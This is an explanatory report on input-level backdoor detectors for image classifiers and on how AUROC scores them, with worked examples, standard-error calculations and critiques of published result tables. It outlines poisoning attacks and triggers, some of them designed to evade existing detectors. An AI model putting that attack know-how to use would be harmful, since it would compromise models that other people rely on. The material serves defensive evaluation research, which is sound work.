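# How AUROC scores backdoor detectors on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and TinyImageNet, and what it hides

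## What does a backdoor detector do, and what is it tested on?

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker hides in a machine learning model during training. The model works normally until an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, and then it outputs a class the attacker chose, the target class. Backdoor detectors try to find such attacks. Many of them give every incoming image a detection score, where higher means more suspicious. Researchers usually summarise the quality of those scores with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random image with the trigger scores higher than a random image without it. Papers report one AUROC for each attack and dataset, and then an average. The attacks, images and networks used differ a good deal from paper to paper.

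### A backdoor in one image

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) stamped a square in the bottom-right corner of 600 out of 50,000 training images of handwritten digits, relabelled those 600 as 7s, and trained a network on the full set. The network classified an ordinary 8 correctly, but it classified the same 8 as a 7 when the square was added. It also classified other digits with the square as 7s. Here the square is the trigger and 7 is the target class. Images with the trigger are called poisoned, and images without it are called clean.

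The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. In this example it was 99.86%. Accuracy on clean digits was 98.86%, about what a network without a backdoor achieves. Testing the network on ordinary digits would therefore not reveal the backdoor, because none of them carries the square. The owner also can't test for the trigger directly, because it could have any shape, size or position.

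Comparing a suspect network's accuracy with that of a clean one does not help much either. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained one clean network and nine backdoored ones on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The clean network classified 93.91% of clean test images correctly. The backdoored networks ranged from 92.50% to 94.15%, and two of them were more accurate than the clean one.

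### Judging images, training sets or whole models

From here on, this report mainly covers input-level detection, which checks images sent to a deployed model. The detector computes a score for each incoming image and flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers often compare this to a firewall. Input-level detection requires no retraining, which suits people who use a model that somebody else built. It can also add little running time. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports a slowdown of about 5% compared with running the model undefended.

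Other defenders act earlier and try to remove poisoned images from the training set. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines two older methods that look for unusual groups in a network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, the combined score reached an AUROC of 0.963 with 5% poisoning, but fell to 0.545 with 10% poisoning, hardly better than guessing. At 10%, poisoned images make up half of the images labelled with the target class, so a filter can no longer pick them out as a minority. This problem is specific to training sets, since a firewall checks images one at a time.

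Model-level detection gives a verdict on the model as a whole. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) ran each detector five times on every model, using 10 clean models and 10 backdoored models per attack, and counted correct verdicts. A backdoored model counted as detected only if the detector also named the right target class. Input-level papers use the same datasets, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and TinyImageNet (only part of it in this paper), but their scores are not comparable with these. A score of 96% in this paper's tables means that 96% of the verdicts on models were correct, which can't be converted into an AUROC of 0.96 over images.

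Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* that a defender who knows a model is backdoored, and even knows the target class, still cannot tell which of the images assigned to that class are attacks. The tasks overlap a little, though. In *IBD-PSC*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) also used their input-level detector to clean a poisoned training set successfully.

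### The datasets

Most published results use three image collections. CIFAR-10 contains equal numbers of images of ten kinds of object. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs. TinyImageNet is a selection of shrunken images from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Hou and colleagues replaced TinyImageNet with SubImageNet-200, their own 200-class selection with much larger images.

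| Dataset | Classes | Image size (pixels) | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| GTSRB | 43 | varies; usually resized to 32 × 32 | 39,209 | 12,630 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 64 × 64 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| SubImageNet-200 | 200 | 224 × 224 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The TinyImageNet row follows *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026), which gives 500 training images, 50 validation images and 50 test images per class. Guo and colleagues list a million training images for the same dataset, but that almost certainly has an extra zero, since 200 classes of 500 images make 100,000.

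Small images keep these experiments manageable, because every attack on every dataset needs its own backdoored network, trained from scratch or nearly so. Nine attacks on two datasets require 18 networks. Hou and colleagues trained for 200 passes through the data, on a server with two consumer graphics cards. A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a 32 × 32 one, and training takes correspondingly more computation. Le and colleagues treated TinyImageNet as an extension because of "computational constraints", and ran four attacks on it instead of nine. Researchers also reuse datasets partly out of habit, since a new detector is easier to compare with old ones on the datasets that the old papers used.

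### What the triggers look like

The simplest attacks paste or mix a fixed trigger image into the picture. Guo and colleagues describe both with one formula. If *x* is the clean image and *t* the trigger image, the poisoned image is

*x′* = (1 − *m*) ⊙ *x* + *m* ⊙ *t*,

where *m* sets, for each pixel, how strongly the trigger shows through (0 for not at all, 1 for completely), and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. In a patch attack such as BadNets, *m* is 1 inside a small area and 0 everywhere else. The BadNets trigger of Hou and colleagues is a black-and-white grid of 3 × 3 pixels in the lower-right corner, nine pixels out of 1,024. In a blended attack (Blend in the tables), the trigger lies faintly over the picture like a watermark.

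WaNet warps the whole image slightly instead of adding a pattern, so the content stays recognisable and the trigger isn't confined to one spot. Sample-specific attacks produce a different trigger for every image. ISSBA hides the trigger with a neural network designed to conceal information in images, and IAD generates a pattern to fit each input.

A source-specific attack works only on images from certain classes, called the source classes. For example, the trigger might make the model classify a cat as the target class but have no effect on a dog. TaCT uses a fixed trigger, while SSDT, which Mo and colleagues designed as a worst case for existing detectors, uses one that changes from image to image. Researchers compute the ASR for these attacks only on images from the source classes. The attacks are hard to detect because the model's output depends on both the trigger and the ordinary content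 of the image, which makes the network's internal representation of a poisoned image much more like that of a normal one.

These families overlap. SSDT belongs to two of them. Hou and colleagues use WaNet as their example of a sample-specific attack because the same warp changes different pictures in different ways.

### How six detectors score an image

Most of these methods disturb something and check whether the model's prediction survives.

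STRIP blends an input image with randomly drawn clean images and measures the entropy, or randomness, of the model's class predictions for the blends. A trigger pushes these predictions towards the target class, so poisoned images have low entropy. Reversing the sign of the entropy gives them a high detection score.

SCALE-UP makes several brighter copies of an image by multiplying its pixel values by factors such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 and capping them at the maximum. It then records the share of copies that the model gives the same label as the original. Clean images tend to lose their label as they brighten, while poisoned images tend to keep theirs because the model has learned the trigger so thoroughly.

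*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces TeCo, which applies 15 types of corruption to an image at five strengths, records the strength at which each type first changes the model's predicted label, and takes the standard deviation of those strengths. A clean image's label changes at similar strengths across all types, while a poisoned image's label withstands some types but changes at low strengths under others, so its standard deviation is larger.

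IBD-PSC changes the model rather than the image. It makes five copies of the model, multiplies the parameters of their later batch-normalisation layers (which rescale the signals inside the network) by 1.5, and averages the copies' confidence in the label the original model predicted. That confidence falls for clean images and stays high for poisoned ones.

At each layer of the network, TED ranks a set of trusted clean images by how close they are to the input image and records the rank of the first one from the predicted class. A clean input stays close to its own class throughout, but a poisoned input starts near its true class and moves to the target class only in the later layers, so its sequence of ranks deviates from the normal pattern and TED gives it a high score.

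TED++ keeps this procedure and adds a distance limit. If the nearest clean image of the predicted class is too far away at a given layer, that layer receives the worst possible rank. Poisoned images often lie far from all the clean ones even when one of their nearest neighbours belongs to the predicted class, and the limit gives these images a higher score.

The six methods differ in the model access and clean data they require. SCALE-UP and TeCo need only the predicted labels, STRIP needs the predicted probabilities, and the other three need access to the model's internals. TeCo uses no clean images, SCALE-UP can work without them, and the other four require a clean reference set, which is a small set of trusted images used for calibration. When a detector with full access outperforms one that uses only labels, part of the lead may come from the extra information.

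STRIP relies on the trigger surviving blending, so the choice of attacks also matters a lot. Gao and colleagues concentrated on triggers that work on any image, which can reasonably be expected to survive. A source-specific trigger depends on other content in the image, which blending can wipe out.

### The three studies behind the tables

Most of the AUROCs worth examining come from the papers that introduced SCALE-UP, IBD-PSC and TED++. Each compares a new detector with older ones.

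| | Guo and colleagues | Hou and colleagues | Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New detector | SCALE-UP (2023) | IBD-PSC (2024) | TED++ (October 2025) |
| Network | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
| Datasets | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10, GTSRB, SubImageNet-200 | CIFAR-10, GTSRB, TinyImageNet |
| Attacks in the main tables | BadNets, Label-Consistent, PhysicalBA, TUAP, WaNet, ISSBA | BadNets, Blend, PhysicalBA, IAD, WaNet, ISSBA, BATT | BadNets, Blend, Ada-Patch, Ada-Blend, WaNet, Trojan, IAD, TaCT, SSDT |
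| Older detectors | STRIP, ShrinkPad, DeepSweep, Frequency | STRIP, TeCo, SCALE-UP | STRIP, SCALE-UP, IBD-PSC, TED |
| Clean reference set for the new detector | none, or 100 images per class | 100 images in total | 5 images per class |

ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 are standard image classifiers with 18 and 34 layers. Among the attacks, Label-Consistent and TUAP poison only training images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. In PhysicalBA, the trigger's position and appearance can change between training and use, as a real object's would in front of a camera. BATT's trigger is a rotation of the image. Ada-Patch and Ada-Blend are variants of the patch and blended attacks designed with existing defences in mind. In Trojan, WaNet, IAD and SSDT, the attacker controls the training process as well as the data.

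On TinyImageNet, Le and colleagues tested only the BadNets, Ada-Patch, Trojan and SSDT attacks, and compared TED++ only with IBD-PSC and TED. They give the defender five images per class, which makes 50 images on CIFAR-10, 215 on GTSRB and 1,000 on TinyImageNet.

The three studies overlap less than their shared dataset and attack names suggest. CIFAR-10 is the only dataset all three used, and BadNets and WaNet are the only attacks in all three sets of main tables. The main tables of the first two papers include no source-specific attacks, because both teams put their results for the one they tested in an appendix and left them out of the headline averages. In the TED++ tables for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, two of the nine attacks are source-specific. Each paper reports the best average for the detector it introduces, as one would expect, and this is a reason to look at the individual attacks.

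The SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC papers are useful mainly because they introduced a table format with a row for each detector, a column for each attack, an average at the end, and red type for any AUROC that the authors count as a failure. Le and colleagues used this format for their CIFAR-10 and GTSRB results. Newer papers use the two detectors as baselines, and the networks being tested have also changed. *DetectViT* (November 2026) looks for poisoned images in vision transformers, a newer type of image model, by examining their attention weights, which set how strongly each part of an image influences the others. Its baselines include SCALE-UP and TeCo, and the area under the curve is still one of its three measures.

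## How is AUROC computed from poisoned and clean images?

To compute an AUROC, the tester needs a set of images labeled as poisoned or clean. The detector scores every image. For each possible threshold, the tester calculates the share of poisoned images that the detector flags (the true positive rate, TPR) and the share of clean images that it flags (the false positive rate, FPR). Each pair of rates is called an operating point. Plotting TPR against FPR for all the thresholds gives the ROC curve, and the AUROC is the area under that curve. The tester doesn't have to choose a threshold for actual use.

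### A worked example

SCALE-UP is easy to work through by hand because its basic version has only six possible scores. Each score is the share of five brightened copies of an image that keep the original label, so it is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0.

Suppose five poisoned images score 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and five clean images score 1.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.0. These numbers are invented, but a clean image with a perfect score is realistic. Guo and colleagues found that clean images from some classes keep their labels under brightening much better than images from other classes.

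SCALE-UP flags an image if its score is strictly above the threshold, so lowering the threshold step by step gives the following:

| Threshold | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 or 0.4 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.0 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
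| below 0 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The curve starts in the bottom-left corner, where the detector flags nothing, and ends in the top-right corner, where it flags everything. Straight lines join the points. The area under the curve splits into four strips. The first, between an FPR of 0 and 0.2, is a triangle with an area of 0.06. The second, between 0.2 and 0.4, has an average height of 0.9 and so an area of 0.18. The curve runs along the top of the plot for the last two strips, which have areas of 0.40 and 0.20. The four areas add up to an AUROC of 0.84.

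### The same number from counting pairs

There is a second way to get 0.84 that doesn't involve a curve at all. Compare every poisoned image with every clean image and count how often the poisoned one scores higher:

AUROC = (pairs where the poisoned image scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (poisoned images × clean images)

The example has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. Each of the three poisoned images with a score of 1.0 scores higher than four clean images and ties with one, which gives 4.5 points per image. The poisoned image with a score of 0.8 is higher than four clean images and lower than one, which gives 4 points. The one with a score of 0.4 is higher than three, ties with one and is lower than one, which gives 3.5 points. The total is 21 points out of 25, so the AUROC is 0.84.

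A grid drawn on the ROC plot shows why the two methods agree. It has one row for each poisoned image and one column for each clean image, so each cell stands for one pair and has an area of 1/25. As the threshold falls, the curve moves up one row each time the threshold passes a poisoned image's score, and one column to the right each time it passes a clean image's score. The cells under the curve in a clean image's column belong to the poisoned images that the detector has already flagged, which are the ones that scored higher than that clean image. Adding up the area column by column therefore gives the number of pairs in which the poisoned image scores higher, divided by 25.

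When poisoned and clean images have the same score, the threshold passes them together. The curve then cuts diagonally across the block of cells they share, so half of the block lies under it. In the example, three poisoned images and one clean image share the score 1.0. Their block has three cells, so the triangle at the left edge of the plot covers 1.5 cells, an area of 0.06.

All of this also applies outside backdoor detection. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, drew on earlier work in psychology to explain the equivalence to radiologists who were comparing scanners. They also noted that the pair count is the Wilcoxon (or Mann–Whitney) statistic, which statisticians already used to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. The proof makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. Only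 their order matters, so multiplying every score by 100 or taking its square root leaves the AUROC unchanged.

### What 1.0, 0.5 and lower values mean

An AUROC of 1.0 means that every poisoned image scores higher than every clean one, so at least one threshold separates the two groups perfectly. It does not measure how wide the gap between the groups is or where that gap lies in the range of scores.

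An AUROC of 0.5 means that poisoned images score higher than clean ones in exactly as many pairs as they score lower. A detector that assigns random scores gets close to 0.5, and one that gives every image the same score gets exactly 0.5, because every pair is a tie. The AUROC is also 0.5 if half of the poisoned images score above all the clean ones and the other half score below all of them, even though a high threshold would catch half of the poisoned images without flagging any clean ones.

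An AUROC below 0.5 means that the clean image scores higher than the poisoned one in more pairs than the reverse. Reversing the sign of every score turns an AUROC of *A* into 1 − *A*, so 0.2 would become 0.8. *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data*, a paper on classifying tumours by gene activity, takes the larger of the two values as the performance of a measurement. That is reasonable when labelled data show which direction is right. The user of a backdoor detector has no labelled attacks and has to fix the direction in advance, so a value below 0.5 should not be converted to 1 − *A*.

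### Ties and coarse scores

The curve in the example has a gap on its left side. The strictest threshold that flags anything is 0.8, and it flags 20% of the clean images, so no threshold gives an FPR of 5% or 10%. The straight line from the corner to the first point is interpolated, and the detector can't reach the operating points between them by moving its threshold.

A user could reach the points on the line by flagging images at random. For example, tossing a coin for every image that scores 1.0, and flagging it only on heads, would give an average TPR of 0.3 and an average FPR of 0.1, which is the midpoint of the line. In practice, this is what counting a tie as half a win means. Probably nobody would run a firewall this way, though, because it would let through, on average, half of the poisoned images with the highest score.

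The rule for ties matters a lot when scores are coarse. Four of the 25 pairs in the example are ties, and counting them as losses would give an AUROC of 0.76, while counting them as wins would give 0.92. With fine-grained scores there are hardly any ties, so the choice makes no difference. *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics*, a 2025 paper on models of where species live, explains that the plotted curve is a staircase of vertical and horizontal lines when there are no ties, and that ties replace some of the steps with diagonals. STRIP's entropy and IBD-PSC's averaged confidence can take practically any value within their range, so their curves should be staircases. The curve for the basic version of SCALE-UP can have at most five points between the two corners, however many images the tester uses.

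Guo and colleagues also have a version of SCALE-UP that uses clean reference images to adjust each score according to the predicted class. This breaks ties between images that the model assigns to different classes, but not within a class. Successful poisoned images are all assigned to the target class, so they still have only six possible scores.

Human readers have the same problem. In Hanley and McNeil's worked example, one person rated 109 CT scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Counting pairs gives an area of 0.893, while a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gives 0.911. They conclude that coarse scales tend to underestimate the area, because the straight lines between points fall below the smooth curve a finer scale would produce. For a radiologist, the higher figure is arguably fairer, since the reader's impression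 of a scan is finer than five categories. For SCALE-UP, it would be misleading, because there is no finer measurement behind the detector's six scores and users can only choose thresholds that separate those scores.

### How precise is an AUROC?

The test images are a sample, and a different sample would have produced a slightly different AUROC. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for it, where *A* is the AUROC, *P* the number of poisoned images and *C* the number of clean ones:

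SE = √( [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*P* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*C* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*P* × *C*) )

Here *Q*₁ is the chance that two random poisoned images both outscore one random clean image, and *Q*₂ is the chance that one random poisoned image outscores two random clean images. A tester with all the scores can estimate both by counting. Hanley and McNeil also offer a shortcut that needs only the AUROC:

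*Q*₁ = *A* / (2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*² / (1 + *A*)

The shortcut assumes that the scores follow an exponential distribution, but the standard error barely changed when Hanley and McNeil tried other distributions. The formula is therefore useful for published tables, which give AUROCs but not individual scores. People who have the scores often use another method. For example, the *roctab* command in Stata, a widely used statistics package, applies a 1988 method by DeLong and colleagues unless the user asks for Hanley and McNeil's.

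For an AUROC of 0.9 from 50 poisoned and 50 clean images, *Q*₁ is 0.818, *Q*₂ is 0.853 and *A*² is 0.81. The sum in the square brackets is 2.58. Dividing it by 2,500 gives 0.00103, and the square root, 0.032, is the standard error. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 0.84 to 0.96. At an AUROC of 0.7, the standard error is 0.052 and the interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.80.

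The range is this wide because the 2,500 pairs all come from the same 100 images, so they aren't independent. If a single poisoned image drops from the top of the ranking to the bottom, it loses 50 pairs and lowers the AUROC by 0.02. With independent pairs, the standard error at 0.9 would be only 0.006. According to the formula, the 2,500 pairs give about as much information as 87 independent ones.

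The table below applies the formula to larger test sets. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many images.

| AUROC | 50 + 50 images | 200 + 200 | 1,000 + 1,000 | 10,000 + 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| 0.70 | 0.052 | 0.026 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| 0.90 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| 0.95 | 0.023 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

The right-hand column is roughly what the full CIFAR-10 test set allows. Guo and colleagues used clean and poisoned versions of the full test set and added a slightly noisy copy of every image. The copies don't double the information, because a noisy copy usually gets about the same score as the original.

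Symmetric intervals like these don't work for AUROCs close to 1. TED++ has an AUROC of 0.9944 against BadNets on CIFAR-10. If that came from 50 poisoned and 50 clean images, the interval would run from 0.980 to 1.009, but an AUROC can't exceed 1. At exactly 1.0 the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a perfect result on 100 images doesn't prove that the detector never makes mistakes. Hanley and McNeil recommend an asymmetric interval, one that extends further below the estimate than above it, when the expected number of wrongly ranked pairs (counted as independent pairs) is below five. With 50 images of each kind, that happens when the AUROC is above about 0.95, as it is in many published results.

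According to Hanley and McNeil, a study comparing two detectors needs 228 poisoned and 228 clean images per detector to have an 80% chance of confirming a true difference between AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.95. They add that this applies when each detector scores a separate set of images. Two detectors that score the same images will often make mistakes on the same ones. A paired test can use this overlap to detect smaller differences, but it requires each detector's score for every image.

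The standard error also covers only the choice of test images, and not other sources of variation such as the clean images a detector uses for calibration. Le and colleagues ran TED against WaNet on CIFAR-10 with 20, 10, 5 and 2 reference images per class and got AUROCs of 0.8660, 0.7556, 0.9652 and 0.9180. TED did far better with 5 images per class than with 10, although more reference data should help, or at least not hurt. Even if each AUROC came from only 50 poisoned and 50 clean images, the gap between those two results would be about four times its standard error. So something besides the choice of test images probably contributed to the gap, and the choice of reference images is an obvious candidate.

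### Working out the sample size from a table

The assumption in those calculations can be partly checked, because the number of images limits the values an AUROC can take. With 50 poisoned and 50 clean images there are 2,500 pairs, so without ties the AUROC must be a multiple of 1/2,500, or 0.0004. In the main CIFAR-10 table of Le and colleagues, all 18 AUROCs for TED and TED++ are multiples of 0.0004. For example, 0.9944 is 2,486/2,500 and 0.8636 is 2,159/2,500. An arbitrary number with four decimals has a one-in-four chance of being such a multiple, so the chance that 18 of them all would be is about one in 69 billion.

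This settles the number of pairs fairly well, but 25 images of one kind and 100 of the other would also make 2,500. The same table has a second measure that helps to tell these apart. F1 is the harmonic mean of the TPR and the precision, which is the share of flagged images that really are poisoned. It works out as

F1 = 2 × *TP* / (*TP* + *FP* + *P*),

where *TP* is the number of poisoned images flagged, *FP* the number of clean images flagged, and *P* the number of poisoned images in the test. A detector that flags all 50 poisoned images and three clean ones has an F1 of 100/103, or 0.9709. That exact value appears three times in the TED and TED++ rows. Of the 18 F1 values in those rows, 17 match some whole-number count with 50 poisoned images. Fewer than one in eight of the four-decimal numbers between 0.8 and 1 can arise in this way, so the match is unlikely to be luck.

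The remaining F1 value, 0.8788 for TED++ against WaNet, fits no count with 50 poisoned images. The table also gives the average of the nine F1 values for TED++ as 0.9581, but they average 0.9208, so that part of the table may contain an error or two. A test with 100 poisoned and 25 clean images would account for the 0.8788. But then the F1 of 0.8909 against Ada-Blend would mean that TED++ flagged 22 of the 25 clean images, which is hard to believe, because Le and colleagues set the threshold to limit false alarms.

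On GTSRB and TinyImageNet, the AUROCs for TED and TED++ follow a slightly finer pattern: they are multiples of 1/5,000, which is what 2,500 pairs would produce if some were ties and counted as half. Ties are plausible because both detectors build their scores from whole-number ranks, so two images with the same sequence of ranks get the same score. A handful of values, such as 0.9257 and 0.8247, don't fit this pattern. They come from a later experiment in which Le and colleagues removed whole classes from the reference set.

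The code that Le and colleagues released also suggests that they used 50 poisoned and 50 clean images. Its instructions give a default of 50 test samples but don't specify whether that means 50 of each kind. The paper also didn't always use the defaults. For example, the default number of reference images per class is 20, but the main tables used five. The count of 50 poisoned and 50 clean images is therefore an inference, though a pretty safe one.

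The number of images affects how far the smaller differences in the table can be trusted. Against WaNet on CIFAR-10, TED scored 0.9652 and TED++ scored 0.9172. The difference of 0.048 is about 1.4 standard errors if the samples were independent, so it could easily be chance. Against Ada-Blend the two scored 0.6228 and 0.9308, a gap too large for sampling error to plausibly explain. The inference about the number of images doesn't carry over to the other rows. Six of SCALE-UP's nine AUROCs on CIFAR-10 and four of STRIP's are not multiples of 1/5,000 (SCALE-UP's 0.9643 against BadNets, for instance), so Le and colleagues probably tested those two detectors on a different number of images. IBD-PSC is less clear, since only one of its nine values, the 0.4853 against SSDT, is not a multiple of 1/5,000.

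A detector with an AUROC of 1.0 can still flag clean images. Against TaCT on CIFAR-10, TED++ has an AUROC of 1.0000 but an F1 of 0.9524, or 100/105. With 50 poisoned and 50 clean images, this F1 means that TED++ caught every poisoned image but also flagged five clean ones. Some threshold would have separated the two groups perfectly, but the one Le and colleagues set from the clean reference images was a little too low.

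Small test sets are even less informative about false alarms than about the AUROC. With 50 clean images, the FPR can only move in steps of 2%, so the test cannot measure any rate between zero and 2%. If a threshold flags none of the 50, the true FPR could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the FPR is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean images with no false alarms.

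## Why do papers report AUROC rather than another measure?

AUROC lets a paper compare backdoor detectors without choosing a threshold for each one. Someone who plans to use a detector would probably prefer two simpler numbers, the share of attacks it catches and the share of clean images it flags by mistake, but both depend on the threshold, so a paper that compares five detectors would have to choose five thresholds. AUROC also has other properties that help when comparing detectors across many attacks.

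### The case for AUROC

AUROC measures only how well a detector's score ranks poisoned images against clean ones. A detector can rank images almost perfectly and still do badly because its threshold was chosen on a different dataset. Ignoring the threshold makes sense for research on new scores, because a user can move a badly placed threshold but can't do much about a score that mixes up poisoned and clean images.

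AUROC depends only on the order of a detector's scores, so it can also compare detectors that score inputs in different ways, such as STRIP, which uses entropy, and SCALE-UP, which uses the share of labels that stay unchanged.

The share of poisoned images in the test doesn't matter either. TPR involves only the poisoned images and FPR only the clean ones, so adding thousands of clean images makes the AUROC more precise but doesn't push it up or down. Plain accuracy doesn't have this property. If 1% of the images are poisoned, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Nobody knows what share of the images sent to a deployed model will carry a trigger, so it helps to have a measure that doesn't require a guess. (The share of poisoned images in the *training* set is another matter, since it changes the network itself and can change the AUROC a lot.)

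AUROC's chance level is 0.5 on any dataset, with any number of classes, so a reader who sees 0.52 needs no other details of the test to know that the detector is close to useless. Several alternatives have no fixed chance level.

### How AUROC entered the field

STRIP (2019) did not rely on AUROC. Gao and colleagues chose a false rejection rate (the FPR) in advance, such as 1%, set the entropy threshold from clean images to match, and measured the resulting false acceptance rate (1 − TPR). They reported a false acceptance rate below 1% for the triggers they tested, so one operating point was an adequate summary.

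AUROC was already standard in out-of-distribution detection, the task of finding inputs unlike anything in the training data. As in backdoor detection, each image gets a score, and the right threshold depends on the application. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2017) used AUROC for this reason. It also reported the area under the precision–recall curve because AUROC does not account for how rare the positives are.

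The SCALE-UP paper connects backdoor detection with out-of-distribution detection. Guo and colleagues modelled their sets of poisoned and clean test images on a 2018 paper on the latter, including the slightly noisy copies, which they added to keep detectors from overfitting the test sets. They adopted AUROC but not the area under the precision–recall curve. They justify AUROC in one sentence, citing two earlier backdoor defences. These are a later version of STRIP that also covers other kinds of data, and AEVA, which doesn't judge images.

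Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, used AUROC to score verdicts on whole models. AEVA computes an anomaly index for each class of a network, and a high index suggests that the class is the target of a backdoor. The ROC curve shows how many infected and clean models the method flags as the threshold on that index moves. They trained 240 infected and 240 clean networks for each of three datasets, which is a small sample for estimating AUROC. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, an AUROC of 0.9 from 480 models has a standard error of about 0.015, several times as large as for the full CIFAR-10 test set. They also reported the share of correct verdicts at a threshold of 4, which they had chosen on a separate set of models.

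The precedent was weaker than the citation suggests, since one of the two papers had a different task with different units. That doesn't make AUROC a bad choice for images, but SCALE-UP did not argue for it against other measures. Later papers had a reason to report AUROC too, because a new detector is easiest to compare with SCALE-UP on the same measure.

### What 183 papers report

Backdoor research as a whole reports the ASR more often than AUROC. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. The ASR was the most common measure, and about 65% of the papers at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported it. For accuracy on clean images, the shares were 48% and 39%. AUROC was less common than either, probably because many defences repair a network or change how it trains. These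 defences don't score images, so they have no ROC curve.

More than 73% of the defences used CIFAR-10 or MNIST (handwritten digits), while only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In the review's conclusion, 73% is given as the share that used *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10, but this is probably a mistake, because most of the papers used three datasets. BadNets and Blend were the most common attacks, and the newest of the five most popular attacks dated from 2021. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to get around it.

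Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, of which 2,798 succeeded. They combined five attacks, four network architectures and several poisoning rates on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, and mainly measured ASR and clean accuracy. The results depended heavily on the setup:

- NAD, a repair method, kept clean accuracy above 90% on MNIST and reduced the ASR to below 20%. On ImageNet-1K it left networks with an accuracy of 0.1%.
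- Trap and Replace, which changes the training process, cut the ASR on CIFAR-100 to about 7% with one architecture but only to about 51% with a vision transformer.
- In ten repeats of a single BadNets experiment on CIFAR-100, the remaining ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences.

With no attack present, networks protected by SCALE-UP, one of the defences, averaged 62% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 20% on ImageNet-1K. The same four architectures average about 80% and 69% without any defence. Accuracy probably fell because SCALE-UP flagged many clean images.

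These experiments are only indirect evidence about AUROC. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, so a defence whose threshold suits CIFAR-10 could fail on ImageNet-1K even if it still ranked the images well. A misplaced threshold ruins clean accuracy but leaves the AUROC unchanged. This is an advantage for comparing scores, but a drawback for predicting how a detector will behave when somebody downloads the code and runs it.

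### The alternatives and what they cost

| Measure | Needs a threshold | Changes with the share of poisoned test images | Value if the detector flags or scores at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | no | no | 0.5 |
| TPR and FPR | yes | no | TPR equals FPR |
| F1 | yes | yes | up to 0.67 if half the images are poisoned, up to 0.02 if 1% are |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | no | yes | the share of poisoned images |
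| DER | yes | no | about 0.5 |

Papers on cleaning training sets often report TPR and FPR, perhaps because a filter has to decide which images to remove. *PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures how far the model's confidence in its prediction falls after randomly switching off parts of the network. Confidence tends to fall less on poisoned images, so PSBD flags every training image whose drop is below the 25th percentile of the drops on a set of clean validation images. If clean training images behaved exactly like the validation images, the FPR would be 25%. In the experiments it averaged 13.6% on CIFAR-10, 19.2% on GTSRB and 12.1% on TinyImageNet. The paper puts its AUROC results in an appendix.

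In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) also set their threshold from clean images but aim for far fewer false alarms. SCR reconstructs each image's internal features from those of trusted images of the same class, then looks for a shift that many of the reconstruction errors share. Its average FPR was below 2% on each of the three datasets they tested.

Reporting a TPR and an FPR often doesn't settle which detector is better. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned, Yang and colleagues report a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 11.31% for PSBD, and 98.20% and 1.02% for SCR. Out of 50,000 training images, PSBD therefore removed all 500 poisoned ones and about 5,600 clean ones, while SCR missed nine poisoned images and removed about 500 clean ones. Most people would choose SCR, but Yang and colleagues put PSBD's result in bold because their table marks the highest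 TPR whatever the FPR.

Comparing TPRs at the same FPR would solve this. Gao and colleagues effectively did so in 2019 by fixing the false rejection rate. But somebody has to choose the rate, and a low rate requires many clean test images.

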